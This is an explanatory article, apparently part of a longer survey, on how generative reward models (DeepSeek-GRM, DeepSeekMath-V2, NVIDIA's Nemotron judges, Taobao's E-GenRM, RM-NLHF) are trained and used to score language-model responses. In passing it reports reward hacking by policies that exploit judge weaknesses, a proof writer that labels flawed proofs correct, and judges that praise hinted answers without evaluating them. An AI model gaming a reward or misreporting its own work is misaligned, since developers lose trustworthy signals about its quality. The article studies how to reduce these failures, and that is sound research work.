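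For GenRM, Zhang and colleagues similarly showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote its checks. A correct solution contains steps to check a wrong one against, but a hint contains only the verdict, so a model can praise the response it was told is best without evaluating it. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that some hinted critiques took this kind of shortcut, especially on reasoning tasks, and the filter could not catch them because their scores were in the right order.

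The hinted judgements improved the model's benchmark results, but less than the judgements it had reached unaided. After the first stage, the model averaged 68.8 across four test sets. Leaving out the hinted examples lowered that score by 0.8 points, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4.

### Second stage: a reward for the right order

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge itself in the position of the policy. It writes a group of judgements for the same prompt and responses, and a simple rule rewards each one:

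reward = +1 if the best response gets a strictly higher score than every other response, and −1 otherwise

Here is what the rule gives for some possible scores, with the best response always listed first:

| Scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| 10, 1 | +1 |
| 9, 8 | +1 |
| 3, 2 | +1 |
| 8, 5, 5, 5 | +1 |
| 8, 8 | −1 |
| 8, 8, 2, 1 | −1 |
| 7, 8 | −1 |

When there are two or more responses, the rule looks only at the order. A judge earns as much for 9 against 8 as for 10 against 1, so nothing in the rule teaches it to spread its scores over the scale. Nor does it matter whether the scores sit at the top of the scale or the bottom. Ties are the exception. A tie for first place costs as much as choosing the wrong response, while ties among the losers cost nothing. (A single response has no order to check, so there the score must match its label exactly.)

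Training might indirectly favour a wider gap between scores because noise is less likely to turn it into a tie. If a judge's scores vary by a point from one judgement to the next, 8 against 7 will sometimes come out as a tie, but 9 against 5 will not. This pressure probably exists, but scoring the 8 and the 7 more consistently would reduce ties just as well. The pressure also disappears once the order is reliable. If every judgement in a GRPO group receives +1, all the advantages are zero and the reward produces no update, even if the judge always gives scores as close as 9 and 8.

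Many reinforcement learning set-ups add a small reward for correct formatting so that software can find the score. Instead of this reward, Liu, Wang and colleagues used a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference copy of the model, which already formatted its output correctly. They expected the penalty to limit biases too.

Reinforcement learning raised the average from 68.8 to 69.9. It helped more, raising the average from 66.1 to 68.7, when the model had skipped the filtered judgements in the first stage and learned only from general instruction data. So the model can learn most of what the filtered examples contribute from a reward of +1 or −1 alone. When the model wrote its critique without first writing criteria, the average fell from 69.9 to 67.5. That 2.4-point loss is larger than the 1.1-point gain from reinforcement learning, and it is better evidence for self-written criteria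 than the GPT-4o experiment because this model had been trained to use them.

### Adding up the votes

A single judgement still ends in one of ten integers. To get more out of the model, Liu, Wang and colleagues sample k judgements of the same responses and add the scores:

total for a response = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ

The researchers add up each response's scores from k judgements, which they call voting. Each score lies between 1 and 10, so the total lies between k and 10k and can take 9k + 1 values. Eight judgements give 73 possible totals, from 8 to 80, and 32 judgements give 289. Dividing the total by k gives an average on the original scale, in steps of an eighth of a point for eight judgements. The researchers shuffle the responses before each judgement so that a bias towards whichever comes first does not always help the same one.

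Eight votes can give at most 73 different totals, and voting makes scores finer only where the judgements differ. If the judge only writes 7 or 8, eight votes give nine possible totals, from 56 to 64. If it writes 8 for both responses every time, both total 64 after eight votes, and adding more votes does not separate them.

Adding up several votes breaks many ties, but it breaks some of them in favour of the worse response. Suppose a judge gives only 7s and 8s, and the better response gets an 8 in 60% of judgements and the worse one in 50%, independently. A single judgement ties them half the time, puts the better one ahead 30% of the time and the worse one ahead 20% of the time. With eight votes, ties fall to 18% and the better response leads 56% of the time, but the worse one also leads more often, about a quarter of the time. A difference of one or two points between totals is therefore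 weak evidence that one response is better.

DeepSeek-GRM has a better source of variation than random wording, because each judgement starts with its own list of criteria. One list might give more weight to whether the bread advice works for the whole week, and another to whether its reasons are correct, so the wrong explanation about the fridge counts for more in some votes than in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that each set of criteria is like one point of view, and that combining more sets comes closer to covering all the reasons people prefer a response.

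Voting over eight sampled judgements raised the four-benchmark average by 2.7 points compared with a single judgement. In the researchers' own version of Critique-out-Loud, eight votes added only 0.3 points, which fits the explanation that its scalar layer responds little to differences between critiques.

Much of DeepSeek-GRM's 2.7-point gain from eight votes only recovers what it lost to random sampling. A single sampled judgement scored 67.9, two points below the 69.9 it reached with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. Critique-out-Loud lost only 0.2 points to sampling. Compared with greedy decoding, eight votes added 0.7 points for DeepSeek-GRM and 0.1 for Critique-out-Loud, so DeepSeek-GRM still benefits more from voting. A developer choosing between one judgement and eight can expect the smaller gain of 0.7 points. Going from eight votes to 32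 added another 0.4 points for DeepSeek-GRM.

### A second model to throw out bad votes

Simple voting gives a careless judgement as much weight as a careful one. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a scalar one called the meta reward model, to score the judgements. It takes the prompt, the responses and one complete judgement, with its criteria, critique and scores, and outputs a number for how likely that judgement is to be right. The researchers keep the half of the judgements that the meta reward model rates highest and add up only the scores in those.

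An invented case with four votes shows the effect:

| Judgement | Response A | Response B | Meta score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 0.1 | no |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.8 | yes |
| Total of all four | 28 | 28 | | |
| Total of those kept | 15 | 13 | | |

All four votes together tie the two responses, but the two that are kept put A ahead. Discarding half the votes also leaves fewer possible totals, 145 when 16 of 32 votes are kept. The method assumes that the benefit of keeping only the better votes outweighs the loss of finer totals.

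Filtering votes with the meta reward model raised the average benchmark score. Eight votes with the filter scored 72.0, more than 32 votes without it, and 32 votes with the filter scored 72.8. Keeping only the best of the 32 judgements gave 71.5, so the filter is better at removing poor votes than at picking one reliable vote.

It is less clear that the meta reward model recognises poor *critiques*. Its training label for each judgement records whether the scores put the best response strictly first, the same test as in the other two stages, so a critique full of invented faults counts as good if its scores pass. A scalar model could predict that label by scoring the responses itself and checking whether the judgement's scores agree. If it does this, the combined system is partly a scalar reward model choosing among written judgements, and the critiques it keeps would not fully explain the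 final score.

### Results on four benchmarks

All figures are percentages, and the overall figures are averages across four test sets. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference uses people's votes between chatbot answers, and PPE Correctness uses problems whose answers a program can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across many everyday tasks. The scalar model and Critique-out-Loud in the table are the researchers' own versions at the same size.

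| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

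Even with one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM's overall score is 1.3 points higher than the scalar model's, but only because the scalar model does badly on RMB. Over the other three test sets, the scalar model averages 72.2 and DeepSeek-GRM 70.2. With 32 votes and the meta model, DeepSeek-GRM averages 73.6 on those three, ahead of the scalar model, but it uses many times the compute.

DeepSeek-GRM's clearest weakness is PPE Correctness, where the scalar model beats a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement by 6.9 points and 32 filtered votes only halve the gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up on hidden features of a correct solution, while a generative judge must reason well enough to check the solution in writing. Their judge did better on such problems when it had a reference answer or reasoned at greater length. The meta reward model, itself a scalar model, brings its largest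 gain, 2.8 points, on this test set, which may support their explanation.

The researchers also compared taking more votes with using a bigger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model that had been through the first training stage, and eight votes with the meta model did better than either. If the judgements are of similar length, the 32 votes take around 23 times as much arithmetic as the single judgement, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. However, the smaller model needs less memory, and its votes can run in parallel.

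Running the votes in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation, which Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge is an obstacle to using generative reward models at scale in reinforcement learning. In the DeepSeek run with 64 responses per question, eight votes on each response would mean 512 scores per question, and the model would also have to write the critiques behind them.

They also did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM. Every result in the table comes from judging existing responses, one of which was already known to be the best. A policy in training keeps producing new responses and moves towards whatever scores well, including mistakes the judge tends to miss. The paper does not test how well the judge would work under those conditions.

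### How DeepSeek used such models afterwards

DeepSeek does not seem to have intended DeepSeek-GRM as its own production reward model. In the model card for the 16- and 27-billion-parameter versions, it recommends its general model DeepSeek-V3 for production because V3 is larger and has newer training data. The company's later reports do describe training policies with generative reward models, but their set-ups differ from the one in the 2025 paper.

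The fullest account concerns mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge, which they call a verifier, and then used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives one of only three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward in training depended on how close it came to them:

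reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward is zero if the output is in the wrong format. Unlike the rule for DeepSeek-GRM, it attaches a meaning to each point on the scale. A verifier gets half the reward for scoring a perfect proof 0.5 and none for scoring it 0, so it loses reward if it ranks proofs correctly but scores them all too low.

A drawback of rewarding closeness is that it can make the middle of the scale a safe choice. Suppose the verifier assigns a proof a 40% chance of being a 1, a 20% chance of being a 0.5 and a 40% chance of being a 0. Answering 1 or 0 earns 0.5 on average, while answering 0.5 earns 0.6, even though 0.5 is the least likely to be right. In general, the best answer under this rule is the median of the verifier's probability distribution. The rule therefore encourages hedging only when the verifier is unsure how good a proof is.

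Shao and colleagues also have a second model, a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems listed by the verifier really exist and whether they justify the score. It learned from experts' grades of the verifier's analyses, so a correct score supported by invented faults does not count as good, whereas it would for DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model. They use the meta-verifier's grades to train the verifier's critiques. The average quality of those critiques, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

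DeepSeekMath-V2 combines votes in two ways. To search for the best proof of a hard problem, it starts with 64 candidates, analyses each one 64 times and ranks them by average score. With three possible scores, 64 votes give 129 possible totals, so averaging makes the short scale much finer. To label new proofs as training data for the verifier, it uses the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of these pass the meta-verifier's checks, the proof gets that score. A proof with one real gap is incomplete even if sixty analyses miss the gap, and averaging would hide the few low scores that reflect it. Averaging makes more sense for a condolence letter, where critics can reasonably disagree.

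The trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Human experts marked the proofs. This is good evidence that a policy can learn a great deal from a generative reward model's scores. It is harder to say how much of the result comes from training and how much from the heavy search at the end. Without search, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a comparison on 91 problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier marked the proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with an earlier version of that verifier.

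DeepSeek has published less detail about ordinary prompts. It trained the general model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. Fixed rules set the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, while a generative reward model scored general tasks using criteria specific to each prompt. DeepSeek also used a generative reward model with detailed criteria for some of the search tasks, where it wanted answers to be helpful as well as accurate. The generative reward model therefore doesn't score most of the checkable problems on which DeepSeek-GRM had trailed the scalar model.

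In this set-up the criteria come with the prompt, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes new ones for every judgement. This makes its votes vary, but two responses judged separately may be judged by different criteria. For GRPO, it matters that all responses to a prompt are judged by the same criteria.

The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also differs from the earlier one in that it subtracts the group's mean from each score without dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 then give advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and scores of 4, 7, 7 and 10 give −3, 0, 0 and 3. The earlier formula gives both sets the same advantages. Unless something else rescales the scores, a judge that uses only a narrow part of its scale now produces weaker updates, and a judge trained only to rank responses correctly has not learned how far apart its scores should be.

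By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself, rather than a separate judge, now scores the responses using written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring very robust and requires only a small set of varied human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to the judging. The passage describing this method doesn't give the scoring scale or any measured comparison with a separate judge.

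A model that grades its own answers may miss its own mistakes. If it has wrongly learned that fridges dry bread out, it may repeat the claim in its answer and then find nothing wrong when it grades the answer. Shao and colleagues saw a version of this when they asked their proof writer to produce a proof and assess it in one go. It tended to label the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the proof writer's reward, and the other 24% depended on how well its self-assessment matched that score and stood up to checking. This method still used a separately trained verifier to determine the right assessment.

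## Nemotron 3: helpfulness from 1 to 5 and a six-point comparison used in training

NVIDIA has described how it scores ordinary conversation in much more detail than DeepSeek has. Its report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) covers an open language model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active for each token. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, a generative reward model scored the policy's replies. NVIDIA chose this kind of reward model because recent studies had found that it generalises better than a Bradley–Terry model. It also reduces the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

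The judge is far larger than the policy. It began as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. It reads the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate responses. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then writes three integers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response, and a ranking score from 1 to 6 that compares them.

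NVIDIA (2026) labels each ranking score in the model card for a later version of the judge. A 1 means that Response 1 is much better, a 2 that it is better and a 3 that it is slightly better. Scores of 4, 5 and 6 mean that Response 2 is slightly better, better and much better, respectively. The scale has no value for a tie. The judge might give the two bread answers helpfulness scores of 4 and 2, and a ranking score of 2.

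### The human ratings behind the scores

Most of what is public about the judge's training data concerns HelpSteer3, a collection of human ratings that NVIDIA released in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparisons. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and two different language models responded to each one. The 40,476 pairs of responses cover general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400, judged each pair.

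Each annotator chose one of six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. The dataset codes the options as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, which correspond to the judge's ranking scores of 1 to 6. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not rate them equal.

The researchers then dropped any pair that an annotator had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed best. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest integer.

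Some averages round to 0, a value that no annotator could choose. Since −1 and 1 already differ by 2, this happens only when two of the three annotators rate one response "slightly better" and the third rates the other "slightly better". Ratings of 1, 1 and −1, for example, average 0.33. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but left them out when training their own reward models. The judge's ranking scale also has no number for these pairs, although people found them the hardest to separate.

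The annotators' weighted kappa was 0.89 on the cleaned data. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighting penalises larger disagreements more. The cleaning removed outlying ratings and disputed pairs, so the figure overstates how much people agree when they first see two responses.

Annotators from different companies also used the scale differently. Ratings from Scale AI's annotators, who judged the general, science and programming prompts, cluster around −2 and 2, while those from the company Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses were closer in quality.

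The helpfulness scores probably come from a companion dataset, HelpSteer3-Feedback, in which up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response, starting with a grade such as "mostly helpful" or "slightly helpful". In *RLBFF*, the same research team, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), warn that five-point ratings are hard to calibrate across people because one person's 3 may be another's 4. They used yes-or-no questions about narrow qualities such as clarity. The Nemotron judge keeps the five-point score and adds the ranking, which reduces the calibration problem because annotators can agree on which response is better without agreeing on what a 4 means.

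NVIDIA also added a commercially usable part of a collection of about 140,000 human votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and a synthetic set of safety pairs. For a harmful request, the better response is safe and the worse one complies, often because NVIDIA had used a jailbreak template to provoke compliance. For a harmless request, the better response helps and the worse one refuses. These harmless-request pairs keep the judge from learning that refusing is always good.

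### Rewarding the judge for being close

NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, sampling eight judgements for each pair. Each judgement earned this reward:

R = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

An error is the difference between the judge's number and the human label. Suppose people gave the two responses 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2:

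| Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 4, 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 2, 4 | 5 | −7 |

The best possible reward is 0. DeepSeek-GRM's order-only rule would give the first three judgements the same reward, whereas NVIDIA's rule gives an exact judgement a higher reward than a roughly right one. NVIDIA also trained on every pair in both orders, to discourage the judge from favouring whichever response came first. During training, the judge's accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on NVIDIA's own test set.

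When a judge is uncertain, the formula probably rewards it most for giving the median of its probability distribution over the human score, as with the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. NVIDIA does not discuss this side effect. Raising a score by one point reduces the error by one if the human score is higher than the current score, and increases it by one otherwise. Raising the score therefore lowers the expected error until at least half the probability lies at or below the score.

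Suppose the judge's probabilities for human scores of 1 to 5 are 5%, 35%, 15%, 35% and 10%. The average penalty is 1.0 points for answering 3, 1.1 for answering 4 and 1.2 for answering 2. The best answer is therefore 3, even though the judge assigns 2 and 4 each more than twice the probability of 3. As a result, scores for doubtful cases tend to drift towards the middle of the scale. If most of the human scores are high, they will drift towards 4 instead, because a judge with no information about a response does best by giving the median of all the labels it has seen.

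This should affect the ranking score less, at least where annotators had strong preferences. If the judge puts 45% on a ranking of 2 and 55% on a ranking of 5, the median is 5, so its best answer is 5 rather than a value in between. But if just 10 of those percentage points moved from 5 to 4, the best answer would become 4, "slightly better".

*Nemotron 3 Nano* does not report how often the judge gave each score, so the strength of the pull in practice is unclear. If the pull is strong, two responses that are hard for the judge to assess will often get the same helpfulness score.

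### Sixteen responses in a circle

NVIDIA trained the policy on 128 prompts per step and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. The judge compares two responses at a time, and 16 responses make 120 pairs, so comparing every pair would take 15,360 judgements per step. Each judgement includes written reasoning, and the judge has about seven times as many active parameters as the policy.

NVIDIA arranges the 16 responses in a circle and compares each one only with the next, so response 1 is compared with response 2, response 2 with response 3, and so on, until response 16 is compared with response 1. That makes 16 comparisons per prompt and 2,048 per step. Each response is in two comparisons, and its base reward is the average of its two scores.

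The circle also balances position bias, because each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response comes first, every response gets that half-point once and its average rises by a quarter of a point, which makes no difference to GRPO. But each pair is still judged in only one order, so the balancing works only if the bias is about the same size in every comparison.

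When the two helpfulness scores in a comparison are equal, NVIDIA uses the ranking score to separate them:

new score 1 = score 1 + (3.5 − ranking)

new score 2 = score 2 + (ranking − 3.5)

For two responses that both scored 4, the six rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
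| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

The six-point ranking scale has no neutral point, so no comparison can end in a tie. This helps GRPO, which can't favour either of two responses with the same reward. But even nearly identical responses end up at least a point apart, and a policy often writes nearly identical responses to a simple question.

Oddly, the judge can affect training more by giving two responses the same score and then preferring one than by giving them different scores. Two 4s with a ranking of 2 become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3, while a 5 and a 4 stay one point apart. A ranking of 1 opens a gap of 5 points, though the best and worst helpfulness scores are only 4 points apart. When the scores differ, the ranking has no effect, even if it favours the lower-scoring response.

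When a judge gives two responses the same helpfulness score, it will probably usually rate them 3 or 4 on the six-point comparison, which keeps the gap between their adjusted scores at one point. NVIDIA doesn't report how often wider gaps occur. Dividing the adjustment by six would have kept the gap after every tie-break below one point, the difference between an untied 5 and 4.

An invented circle of four responses shows how the wide gaps can distort the rewards:

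| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | After the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4, 4 | 2 | 5.5, 2.5 |
| B, then C | 4, 3 | 3 | 4, 3 |
| C, then D | 3, 3 | 4 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| D, then A | 3, 4 | 5 | 3, 4 |

The averages are 4.75 for A, 3.25 for B, 2.75 for C and 3.25 for D. B and D get the same reward, even though the judge gave B a 4 in both of its comparisons and D a 3 in both. B's reward fell because it happened to be placed next to A, and D's rose because it happened to be placed next to C. Without the tie-break, B would have shared first place, but it is now below the group mean of 3.5, so the update makes it less likely. Averaging the scores can also bring ties back, as it did for B and D.

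### Longer reasoning and the length control

Nemotron 3 Nano writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the judge receives only the answer. During training with the base reward, NVIDIA found that the policy's responses rapidly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning. This probably happened because longer reasoning improves the answer a little and carries no penalty. NVIDIA does not count it as reward hacking, since the length of the reasoning can't directly affect the judge's score. It considered most of the extra reasoning redundant, because ordinary chat prompts seldom need much.

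Its remedy compares lengths within the group of 16. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0 and the others fall in between in proportion to their length. The reward then changes by

0.5 × (weight − average weight in the group)

If four responses use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and their rewards change by about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. These changes add up to zero, so the group's average reward stays the same. NVIDIA also adjusts rewards for answer length in the same way. A response with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer therefore gains one point relative to a response with the longest of both, as much as a one-point difference in helpfulness.

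The response with the shortest reasoning also gets a half-point bonus, and so does the one with the shortest answer. A response qualifies only if its base reward reaches the 80th percentile of the group, so the policy can't earn a bonus with short, unhelpful responses.

Measuring length within the group avoids penalising hard prompts, for which every response may need to be long. However, the formula always puts the shortest and longest reasoning half a point apart, even if one has 1,000 tokens and the other 1,010. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

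The finished model scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Two open models of similar size, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 57.8 and 48.6. These scores reflect every stage of training, so they don't show how much the generative reward model contributed.

### What NVIDIA changed in 2026

*Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) describes a judge that starts from the same Qwen model but also accepts written principles. NVIDIA used the principles to guide the policy on topics such as safety and its identity. NVIDIA also used the judge throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, alongside tasks that a program can check, and again in a separate final stage.

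By June, NVIDIA had decided that its judge was too weak. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger and more capable policies were increasingly likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. Judges that reason in writing reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge on Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-parameter model, and trained it on more data. It has also released this judge's weights.

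The Ultra judge still writes two helpfulness scores and a ranking. If the prompt contains several principles, it writes all three numbers for each principle and then three overall numbers, and only the overall ones count towards the reward. In one example from the model card, a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One response explains that it has no live data, and the other gives typical temperatures. A principle requires the response to admit that it has no live data, which favours the first. A judge with no principle might prefer the second. NVIDIA trained in several rounds. After each one, it looked for weaknesses and changed the principles and data to address them, without retraining the judge.

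*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also changed where the scores are applied, using them to train a specialised copy of the model called the chat teacher. The released model then learns from the chat teacher and several other specialised models.

NVIDIA later stopped comparing responses in a circle. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), it compares every response with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model. It also replaces the overall score with the average of the scores on the separate criteria. A new version of the Ultra judge was trained with a penalty for long reasoning, so each judgement takes less compute. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller model for which NVIDIA also used a judge trained with such a penalty.

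A fixed opponent still requires only 16 comparisons per prompt, and a response's score no longer depends on which responses are next to it. In the example above, B would no longer lose points for being next to A. Averaging over criteria also gives finer scores. With four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, there are 17 possible averages instead of five overall scores. However, the fixed opponent introduces a new risk, because it could become too easy to beat. If the policy beats it every time, most responses may get top marks, making them hard to rank. NVIDIA does not mention whether it kept the tie-break, and it reports no direct comparison between the circle and the fixed opponent.

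### A judge for shoppers at Taobao

Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba, has tested a policy trained with a generative reward model on its own customers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, built the judge for a shopping agent, a chatbot that looks up products and recommends them. The judge reads the shopper's recent activity and two possible replies. It writes criteria for this particular purchase, each with a weight, and scores both replies on every criterion, with a reason and a reference to the evidence. Software then calculates the overall score:

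overall score = Σ weight × score, summed over the criteria

Unlike the weights that DeepSeek-GRM writes, these determine the result exactly.

Most of the training labels come from what shoppers did next. The researchers start from a purchase and work backwards through the activity that led to it. If a shopper compared three products and bought one, the better reply is a comparison that favours the one they bought. A language model writes the worse reply by changing one thing, such as ignoring a preference the shopper had shown. Annotators checked 500 of the resulting examples and approved 94.2%.

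The judge first learns to imitate evaluations by GPT-5.6-Sol and then trains with GRPO. The GRPO reward depends mainly on whether the judge picks the right reply, and to a lesser extent on factual accuracy. GPT-5.6-Sol checks the claims behind each criterion against the evidence and scores them 0, 0.5 or 1. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter version, removing the reward for factual accuracy lowered the judge's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while removing the reward for picking the right reply lowered it by 19.

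The 27-billion-parameter E-GenRM judge picked the right reply in 82.6% of 373 shopping decisions that experts had labelled. A choice counted only if the judge made the same one after the replies were swapped. The best general model, Gemini-3.8-Flash with a written rubric, reached 80.4%. When E-GenRM could look up product information and reviews, it reached 87.4%.

Sun and colleagues emphasise E-GenRM's 16.4-point lead over a scalar model that they trained from the same base on the same shopping pairs. That model is a weak baseline, because it scored 66.2% while Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9%. Before looking anything up, E-GenRM leads the Skywork model by 5.6 points, but the Skywork model was slightly ahead on the 55 hardest decisions.

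The researchers then trained the shopping agent using GRPO, with E-GenRM as the judge. The agent's overall score in an offline evaluation rose from 0.653 to 0.728, compared with 0.715 when the judge was Gemini-3.8-Flash, calibrated by experts. In a 14-day online test on Taobao, the agent trained with E-GenRM raised the rate of effective shopping assistance by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33. The online result is evidence that a generative judge can improve a product for its users, but the judge's shopping data may account for much of the gain.

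## Training the critique as well as the score

Taobao's E-GenRM was rewarded during training partly for the factual accuracy of its critiques. Many other generative reward models are rewarded only for their verdicts. The model reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better response, and it gets a reward if people preferred the same one. Developers who train this way hope that sound critiques lead to correct verdicts, so that rewarding the verdict improves both.

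Rewarding only the final answer works better for mathematics than for judging. A long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so a model that reaches the right answer has usually reasoned well. But a judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing. Suppose it finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. GRPO then makes every token of the critiques behind those guesses more likely, including the faulty reasons.

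RM-R1 and RRM, two open models from 2025, are examples of verdict-only training. Both reason in writing before choosing, and both were trained by reinforcement learning on whether the choice was right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that RM-R1's training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven test sets from 52.1% to 57.6%, and RRM's raised it to 59.0%. But when the small RM-R1 chose correctly on pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, its critique was still flawed 44% of the time. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are stronger general models.

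In one of the paper's examples, the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It finds both factually correct and prefers the one with the better structure. The human annotator chose the same answer, but because the other one inaccurately blamed the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

### RM-NLHF: comparing critiques with human ones

To reward good critiques, developers need an automatic way to recognise them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested several methods on 49 critiques labelled by hand. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time and the cheaper GPT-5 mini 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 92% and 86% when the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with those of a human critique of the same pair, which gave them something specific to look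 for. The sample is small enough that each critique changes the result by two percentage points, but the gap between the methods is large.

Their training method, RM-NLHF, scores this comparison with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's main arguments that the human also made) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the judge found). A critique passes if its F1 is above 0.5. The judge's reward is then:

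- −1 if the format is wrong
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique fails
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique passes, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1

This measure gives no credit to a judge for finding a real fault that the annotator didn't mention, so some critiques counted as flawed may be sound. The 92% agreement suggests this is uncommon.

Most preference data has no human critiques. For those pairs, the researchers trained a scalar model called MetaRM to read the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and to predict the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. MetaRM learns from human critiques, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's filter for bad votes learned only from whether the scores were in the right order. Because the judge's critiques change during training, a MetaRM trained once at the start became less accurate,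 so the researchers updated it at every step on the pairs that do have human critiques. Giving the critique reward to those pairs and a verdict-only reward to the others worked worse than ignoring critiques.

The critique reward raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average across all seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The published average of 64.8% omits one set.) The difference was much larger when the judges chose among several answers. The researchers had a model write up to eight solutions to each programming problem in HumanEval+, and each judge chose one. With a single attempt, the model solved 77.1% of the problems. The verdict-only judge chose correct solutions for 76.3% of problems from two candidates and 75.0% from eight, so its results got slightly worse with more candidates. RM-NLHF, the judge trained with the critique reward, improved from 77.0% with two candidates to 86.0%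 with eight.

A policy trained for 100 steps with RM-NLHF won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge, averaged over four judging models. Its responses were shorter, so length does not explain the wins. The lead ranged from 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro judged to under 6 when Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5 did.

### Matching reasons one at a time

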